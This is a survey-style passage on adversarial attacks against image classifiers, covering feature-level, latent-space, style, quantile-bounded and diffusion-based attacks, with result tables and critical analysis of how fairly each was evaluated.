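LAFEAT and the latent attack use a classification loss to decide how the features should change. The Feature Disruptive Attack, introduced in *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019), does not. At every layer that applies a nonlinear function, it tries to weaken the activations that are strong in the original image and strengthen those that are weak.

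A convolutional layer produces several activations for each position in the picture, one per channel. The attack compares each activation in the original image with the average over the channels at the same position. It treats those above the average as support for the current label, which Ganeshan and colleagues call a usable approximation. With $H$ for the activations that started above the average and $W$ for those that started below it, the attack maximises

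$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \left(\log\|W(x')\|_2 - \log\|H(x')\|_2\right)$$

Suppose a position has activations of 6, 1, 0 and 1. The average is 2, so only the 6 belongs to $H$. The lengths are 6 for $H$ and 1.41 for $W$, which gives a score of −1.45. If the attack changes the activations to 3, 3, 2 and 2, the score rises to 0.32, and any change of label is a side effect. The groups stay as they were in the original image, so the second activation still belongs to $W$ even though it now equals the one in $H$.

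Ganeshan and colleagues compared the attack with three forms of PGD on ImageNet networks, using five steps of size 2 and a pixel limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. One form raised the cross-entropy loss of the predicted class, and another aimed for the least likely class. The third used Carlini and Wagner's difference between logits as its loss but, as in Mądry and colleagues' tests, was not the original Carlini-Wagner attack. The paper cites DeepFool without running it and leaves out NewtonFool. The table shows the share of images whose predicted label changed.

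| Adversarially trained network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit difference | PGD, least likely class | Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.89% | 97.69% | 80.62% | 99.70% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 91.27% | 89.66% | 61.65% | 99.70% |
| Network with logit pairing | 85.04% | 87.15% | 51.10% | 80.02% |

The first two networks were trained on one-step adversarial examples, and five steps of PGD were enough to change more than nine labels in ten. A higher rate against them shows little about networks trained with PGD. Logit pairing, which also trains the network to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits, resisted somewhat better, and there two of the three forms of PGD beat the feature attack. They did so again with ten steps and a limit of 16. (The paper also reports 100% against two networks trained with ensembles, but all the figures for the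 two are identical, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

The feature attack's main strength is that it pushes the original label far down the ranking. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the original label fell to an average rank of 630 among the 1,000 classes, compared with 282 for PGD with cross-entropy and 39 for PGD with the logit difference. DeepFool, which stops at the nearest boundary, left the original label in the top three on the networks that Mopuri and colleagues tested. The feature attack's images also disrupt models built for other tasks. Ganeshan and colleagues made images on an undefended Inception v3 and gave them to a captioning system built on a fine-tuned copy of that network. The images lowered a standard caption score from 103 to 5, while PGD images made within the same limit lowered it to about 48.

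### Images made on one network and shown to another

Feature-level attacks have also become popular with attackers who can't read the target network's gradients. They make the adversarial image on their own source network and hope that it also fools the target. But the attack may exploit quirks of the source network. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) try to avoid this in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* by attacking only features that matter consistently.

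Their attack makes 30 copies of the image and blanks out a random tenth of the pixels in each. For every copy, it computes the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the activations of one middle layer. Averaging these gradients cancels much of what depends on fine detail and keeps what depends on the object. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average, scaled to length one, and $f_k$ for the layer's activations, the attack minimises

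$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \sum_j \bar\Delta_j\, f_k(x')_j$$

The attack lowers features that support the true class and raises those that count against it. It takes ten signed gradient steps with momentum while the weights stay fixed.

This linearises the true class's logit at a hidden layer instead of at the pixels. If the weights came from the original image alone, the chain rule would make the first step the same as that of an attack on the true class's logit. The first step therefore differs only because the weights are averaged over damaged copies of the image, and in the paper's ablation this averaging clearly outperformed the unaveraged gradient.

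Wang and colleagues used a pixel limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the limit in the main tests of LAFEAT and the Feature Disruptive Attack. The table shows how often images made using two normally trained networks fooled five adversarially trained ones. For each target network, the comparison rows give the highest success rate among six attacks on the final scores.

| Source network and attack | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3, ensemble of 3 | Inception v3, ensemble of 4 | Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble |
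|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, feature importance | 54.5% | 54.9% | 43.9% | 42.0% | 23.5% |
| Inception v3, best on final scores | 41.6% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 47.3% | 31.4% |
| VGG-16, feature importance | 87.8% | 86.3% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 70.8% |
| VGG-16, best on final scores | 69.9% | 66.2% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 49.9% |

The feature attack outperformed attacks on the final scores by 15 to 21 points when VGG-16 was the source, but did worse on two of the five targets when Inception v3 was the source. The choice of source network mattered more than the choice of attack, since even the best attack on VGG-16's final scores did better than the feature attack on Inception v3.

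These percentages are not comparable to white-box rates, because a new attack on the target might succeed where these images failed. The baselines did not include DeepFool, NewtonFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Wang and colleagues used a weakened form of the Feature Disruptive Attack as a baseline. They applied every feature-level attack to a single layer, whereas the original disrupts all the layers together. In their white-box test, the weakened attack fooled an undefended Inception v3 on 81.3% of images, while Ganeshan and colleagues had reached 99.8% with a quarter of the pixel limit. The restriction to one layer probably explains most of the gap, and it makes the comparison between the two feature attacks unfair to the older one.

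### Hidden-layer losses in current evaluations

The standard test does not use hidden-layer losses. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's current standard tool, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on AutoAttack's four component attacks, none of which has a loss at a hidden layer. However, RobustBench also lists, in a separate column, the worst result from AutoAttack and any other evaluation of a network, so a hidden-layer attack can still lower a network's recorded accuracy.

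The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls LAFEAT a significant breakthrough with superior success rates against protected models. This is accurate when LAFEAT is compared with PGD, but its lead over AutoAttack was 0.2 percentage points or less on most adversarially trained networks. There appears to be no published test of LAFEAT, the latent attack or the Feature Disruptive Attack on the leading robust networks of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown whether that small lead persists.

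Newer work gives reasons to expect both lower and higher success rates than Wang and colleagues found for images made on another network. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested attacks that have no access to the target's gradients. The strongest, Square Attack, succeeded on 79.04% of images against an undefended network but on only 16.06% against one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. Square Attack doesn't rely on transfer, but the drop suggests that the older networks in Wang and colleagues' tests were easy targets. However, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that images transfer better when the source network is adversarially trained, and best when the target is too. Its explanation is that adversarial training moves networks towards meaningful features they share. Wang and colleagues were trying to isolate these features, but all of their source networks were normally trained.

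## Attacks that alter features and leave the pixel limit

LAFEAT and the other attacks on hidden layers keep their pixel changes within the same limit as PGD. Some feature-level attacks drop that limit and either edit a learned representation of the image and generate a new image from it, or restrict hidden activations and let the pixels change by any amount. Their success rates against adversarially trained classifiers are often far higher than PGD's, but PGD had to stay within a small pixel limit in the same tests.

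### From an image to a code and back

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, its code. A decoder turns a code back into an image. With $E$ for the encoder, $D$ for the decoder and $a$ for the attacker's edit, the altered image is

$$x' = D(a(E(x)))$$

The attacker looks for an edit that makes the classifier mislabel the resulting image $x'$. Any limit applies to the edit, so nothing directly restricts the distance between $x'$ and the original image $x$.

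Suppose one number in the code controls brightness, and the attacker uses it to brighten a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog by a tenth of the scale. If no pixel is already near the maximum, all 3,072 values rise by 0.1. The L-infinity distance is 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, and the L2 distance is 5.5, eleven times RobustBench's limit of 0.5. The picture still shows the same frog. PGD never produces a change this large during adversarial training, so a mistake on the brighter picture doesn't contradict the robust accuracy measured inside the limit.

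If PGD leaves a network 41% accurate and an edit of the image's latent code leaves it 7% accurate, the second attack can be called stronger only if both attackers had the same access to the network, could change the image by the same amount and left its true class unchanged.

### Changing the style of an image

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, borrow their edit from style transfer, a technique that redraws a photograph in the manner of another picture. Their attack works as follows:

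1. Encode the image with the first layers of VGG-19, a standard image classifier. The code consists of channels, each a grid of activations.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each channel. These count as the image's style, and the pattern of high and low activations counts as its content.
3. Multiply each mean and each standard deviation by its own factor.
4. Decode the result and give the new image to the classifier under attack.
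5. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder, and adjust the factors to make the classifier's error worse. A second loss keeps the new image's code close to the edited code.

The attack repeats the last three steps. For channel $c$ with mean $\mu_c$, an activation $B$ becomes

$$e^{\tau^{\sigma}_c}(B - \mu_c) + e^{\tau^{\mu}_c}\mu_c$$

In untargeted attacks, each $\tau$ must stay between $-\ln 1.5$ and $\ln 1.5$, so the factors range from 2/3 to 1.5. For example, a channel with activations of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a mean of 5. Raising the mean by half and shrinking the spread by a third gives 5.5, 6.8, 8.2 and 9.5. The activations keep their order and relative gaps, which is why Xu and colleagues expect the image to still show the same object.

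The decoder is trained on pairs of pictures from the same class and receives the content of one and the style of the other. This treats every difference within a class as style, although two pictures of dogs can also differ in breed and pose.

The table shows the remaining accuracy, in per cent, of three adversarially trained networks. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. "Decoder only" means that the image went through the encoder and decoder unedited.

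| Network | No attack | PGD | Decoder only | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 77.84 | 41.43 | 77.35 | 7.05 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.97 | 54.02 | 84.01 | 8.64 |
| Training with domain adaptation, SVHN | 84.84 | 52.84 | 84.81 | 2.56 |

The decoder-only column is a control. Decoding alone changed the images by 0.19 in L-infinity, six times the usual limit, but lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only half a point. The errors therefore come from the style edits rather than from poor redrawing.

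The comparison with PGD is unfair because the style attack changed the images much more. On the same network, PGD changed them by 0.03 in L-infinity and 1.51 in L2, while the style attack changed them by 0.27 and 4.08. In the *SDM* test described earlier, a version of PGD with an L2 limit of 3.0 fooled a defended CIFAR-100 network on almost every image. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes to confuse as CIFAR-10, but PGD would probably fool nearly every CIFAR-10 image as well if it could make changes as large as the style attack's. Xu and colleagues say they aren't claiming that their attack is superior, only that defences need to cover features too.

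The style attack might make large changes that people overlook. Xu and colleagues showed 110 people pairs of original and altered pictures for three seconds each and asked which was realistic. They chose the altered picture 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart. In a direct comparison on a defended ImageNet network, 60% preferred PGD's images and 40% the style attack's, but the style attack succeeded on 88% of images and PGD on 58%. The researchers didn't ask the participants what the pictures showed.

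Xu and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on style-attack images and compared it with an undefended network and a PGD-trained one. The table gives the attack success rates. The PGD attack in these tests had a limit of 4/255, half the limit used in training.

| Training | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 99.6% | 100% |
| PGD images | 44.2% | 94.0% |
| Style-attack images | 92.7% | 73.3% |

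Each kind of training helped mainly against the attack whose images it used. Training on style-attack images brought the smaller gain, though Xu and colleagues call this experiment preliminary. A deeper network lowered the style attack's success rate to 66.4%.

### Limits set by activation quantiles

*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) describes a later attack that uses no decoder. The attacker changes pixels by following gradients, as in PGD, but the limit applies to the activations at one or more points inside a reference network, which can be the target or a separate network.

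A fixed limit on activations works badly because a change of 1 may be large for one neuron and trivial for another. Xu and colleagues therefore record each neuron's activations over the training images and limit how far its rank among them may move. If $C_i$ gives the share of training images with a lower activation at neuron $i$, and the original activation is $y_i$, the new one must lie between

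$$C_i^{-1}(\max(C_i(y_i) - \epsilon,\, 0)) \quad\text{and}\quad C_i^{-1}(\min(C_i(y_i) + \epsilon,\, 1))$$

Suppose a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. An activation of 0 may move to the 40th or the 60th percentile, a change of 0.25 in either direction. An activation of 2 is already near the 98th percentile, so it may fall to 1.16 or rise to the highest value in the training data. The attack enforces these limits with a penalty that grows steeply as an activation approaches its limit.

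The limit has to apply just before a ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative activations with zero. A limit applied after the ReLU would miss even large changes below zero. The limit also has to cover every route through the network. Some networks use a shortcut to add a block's input to its output. *D-square-B* (2020), an early version of the work, explains that limiting the two branches separately isn't enough, because their sum can still exceed its own limit.

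The main test used a ResNet-152 adversarially trained on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the true class dropped out of the top five predictions, which is stricter than requiring a change of label. The baseline was the iterative gradient sign method with a pixel limit of 0.04. Xu and colleagues set the quantile attack's limit as a percentage of the average change in rank that this baseline caused.

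| Attack | Success | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 58% | 14.49 | 0.04 |
| Quantile limit, 10% | 61% | 6.65 | 0.11 |
| Quantile limit, 20% | 86% | 15.43 | 0.24 |
| Quantile limit, 40% | 97% | 21.84 | 0.22 |

The evidence for the quantile attack is better than the evidence for the style attack. At 10%, the quantile attack matched the baseline's success rate with less than half its L2 distance. At 20%, its success rate was 28 percentage points higher than the baseline's, with nearly the same L2 distance. However, the baseline is built for L-infinity, and it made much smaller changes by that measure. The Carlini-Wagner attack is the natural comparison in L2, but Xu and colleagues left it out because they took the iterative method to represent pixel attacks in general. They didn't run DeepFool or NewtonFool either.

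They also showed people pairs of real and altered images for five seconds each. With the quantile limit at 40%, people took the altered image for the real one in 36% of pairs. The iterative method fooled people about as often with a pixel limit of about 0.02, but at that limit it succeeded on only 37% of images. The older style attack reached 66% success when it fooled people at a comparable rate. Its inventors called its changes largely imperceptible in 2020, but Xu and colleagues later described them as "quite noticeable in human eyes".

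### Latent space poisoning

Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, use a variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together so that similar codes produce similar images. They compute the mean and spread of the codes for each class. A separate classifier then picks the second most likely class for an image, and the attack adds a vector drawn from that class's statistics to the image's own code:

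$$\text{new code} = \alpha \cdot \text{image's code} + \beta \cdot \text{vector for the second class}$$

A small network adjusts the added vector so that the second class becomes at least as probable as the first. Other losses keep the decoded image similar to the original. The attack does not use the target's gradients, so it has less access to the target than PGD does.

The table gives success rates against adversarially trained networks. CelebA is a set of photographs of faces, which the classifier sorted by gender.

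| Dataset | Latent space poisoning | PGD | PGD's pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 50% | 10.4% | 0.3 |
| SVHN | about 80% | 20.5% | 0.03 |
| CelebA | about 46% | 59.9% | 0.03 |

PGD did better on CelebA despite its small pixel limit. Upadhyay and Mukherjee mark the PGD column as the best public results, so these figures may come from other networks. They also say the PGD results aren't comparable with theirs, because a higher pixel limit makes PGD's noise visible, while a larger edit to the code produces a different image that still looks realistic.

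An altered image can look realistic but belong to a different class from the original. If an attacker turns a 3 into a convincing 8 and the classifier labels it "8", the classifier is right. Upadhyay and Mukherjee describe their images as a hybrid of two classes. They show some of them with the labels people gave, but don't report how often people still saw the original class.

Their MNIST settings add to the doubt. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the classifier kept about 70% accuracy, so the attack succeeded on about 30% of images. The 50% in the table matches the setting with $\alpha$ at 0 and $\beta$ at 1. If $\alpha$ means the same there as in the formula, the image's own code influenced that result only through the small network's adjustment.

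Redrawing the images may also have caused some errors, since the experiments have no decoder-only control like the one used for the style attack. On SVHN, the defended classifier mislabelled about 15% of ordinary images, and the 80% probably includes these.

Upadhyay and Mukherjee attacked the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which comes with no proof that rules out errors within the pixel limit. The attack therefore didn't break a guarantee, although they call the defence certified, a term for defences that have such a proof.

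### AdvFoolGen against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020) compares an attack on learned representations with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on an adversarially trained network. Its generator encodes a picture together with a channel of random noise, samples a code and decodes it. Four training losses keep the codes close to a standard normal distribution, keep the pixels close to the original, make the output hard to tell from real pictures, and push the target network's prediction towards its two least likely classes.

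The table shows the fooling rates on CIFAR-10. The network was retrained on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, except in AdvFoolGen's case.

| Attack | Undefended | Retrained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 92.82% | 9.76% | 35.9% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99% | 8.22% | 39.3% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 9.87% | 26.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 9.2% | 41.25% |
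| AdvFoolGen | 68.5–78.36% | 27.3–58.1% | 59.56–65.26% |

AdvFoolGen is the weakest attack in the first column and the strongest in the other two. Ding and colleagues conclude that its images still fool networks after a defence has stopped the other attacks.

Thakur, Ding and Li don't state whether they reran the baseline attacks against the defended networks, but their separate retraining study shows that they didn't for the retrained one. Subtracting that study's accuracies on stored images from 100 gives exactly the table's 9.87% for DeepFool, 9.2% for Carlini-Wagner and 9.76% for fast gradient sign. Fresh DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks still fooled the retrained network almost every time.

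The figures for the adversarially trained network almost certainly come from stored images too. Ding and colleagues write of "re-attacking" the defended networks, and attribute the Carlini-Wagner result to its images overfitting the original target. A fresh DeepFool attack has no pixel limit, so it would be unlikely to fail on almost three quarters of the images. The 26.5% and 41.25% therefore measure how well stored images transfer, and don't show how either attack performs against adversarial training.

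AdvFoolGen also had a different scoring rule. Ding and colleagues gave the defended network an eleventh class for AdvFoolGen's images and counted a success whenever the network classified one as anything else. An altered image of a frog that is still classified as a frog therefore counts as a success for AdvFoolGen, though it would count as a failure for the baseline.

Ding and colleagues introduced the extra class because they thought it unfair to judge the defence by the original labels. When they kept those labels, the retrained network classified only about 25% of AdvFoolGen's images correctly. The attack might look even stronger when scored this way, but only if the original labels were still correct. Ding and colleagues write that the difference from the original is "obvious to the human eye", that the images mix features of three classes, and that people would label them inconsistently.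 If so, many of the images may not be adversarial examples.

Their claim to need no gradients from the target is also doubtful. The generator's loss depends on the target's predictions, and generators are usually trained on such a loss by passing gradients back through the target.

*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) reports success rates of 86% to 93% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for an attack that also trains a generator. But the classifier is trained as part of the same system, with a loss that falls when it mislabels the generated images. The high success rates show that the classifier learned to mislabel them, and are no evidence about a classifier that someone else has trained to resist attacks.

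### Attackers who ignore the pixel limit

Unrestricted attacks can get around adversarial training by recolouring or redrawing an image. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCOOTER* that a real attacker has no reason to respect a pixel limit. They are right that robust accuracy at 8/255 does not show that a classifier can withstand recolouring, so a developer who expects recoloured pictures needs other tests.

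DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack have no pixel limit either, and they too can fool adversarially trained networks on nearly every image, so a high success rate doesn't favour feature-level attacks in particular. Without a limit, attacks differ in how conspicuous their changes are and in whether people would still give the picture its original label.

Fazlija and colleagues define this with three conditions. Most people must give the altered image the same class as the original, and the classifier must give it a different one. People must also rate altered images as looking as unmodified as real ones, within a stated tolerance.

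### Diffusion-based attacks

Most recent unrestricted attacks use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The attacker adds the classifier's gradient to each step. For an image $x_t$ that is still partly noise, a true class $y$ and a wrong class $\tilde y$, the direction of the step combines

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\tilde y \mid x_t)$$

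The first term points towards natural images of the true class. The second raises the classifier's probability for the wrong class, and $s$ sets its strength. *ScoreAdv* (2025) follows this pattern and also mixes a reference image into each step.

In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue that the second term often adds only a faint pixel pattern, because an ordinary classifier makes mistakes very close to natural images. They average the classifier's logits over several transformed copies of the picture to cancel such patterns. They also steer the diffusion model towards pictures that contain features of both classes, because natural images that fool classifiers often do. For instance, a classifier that associates sharks with the sea may mislabel a shark lying on sand.

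Altering an image's features can make its true class harder to determine. A shark on sand is still a shark, but an image with features of two animals may have no single correct label. Adversarial training could make this problem worse. If it removes the mistakes that lie close to natural images, an attack that follows the classifier's gradient has to add visible features of the wrong class, and adding enough of them changes the image's true class.

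*AdvAD* (2025) is closer to the older attacks. It uses the step-by-step process of diffusion without a trained image generator, and aims for small changes. Its average success rate against four adversarially trained networks was 75.3%. The paper excludes unrestricted attacks from that comparison on the grounds that robustness is comparable only between attacks with similar limits on how much they can change an image.

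Fazlija and colleagues tested three diffusion-based attacks and three that change colours against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench for an L-infinity limit of 4/255. They applied the attacks to 2,966 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. They had 346 people rate real and altered pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

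| Attack | Method | Success | Rating, altered | Rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues allowed a gap of up to 0.2 between the two ratings, and none of the six attacks met the definition. AdvPP had the smallest gap, 1.1, but fooled the network on only one picture in twelve. Natural Color Fool fooled it on more than nine in ten and had the widest gap, 2.7.

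The attacks ran with settings from their original papers, so tuning might raise their success rates. The changes were also more obvious than in some of those papers, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling a robust network may require more conspicuous edits. They asked people only whether a picture looked modified, so they did not test the condition about the true class. That condition matters most for ACA, which they describe as producing entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.
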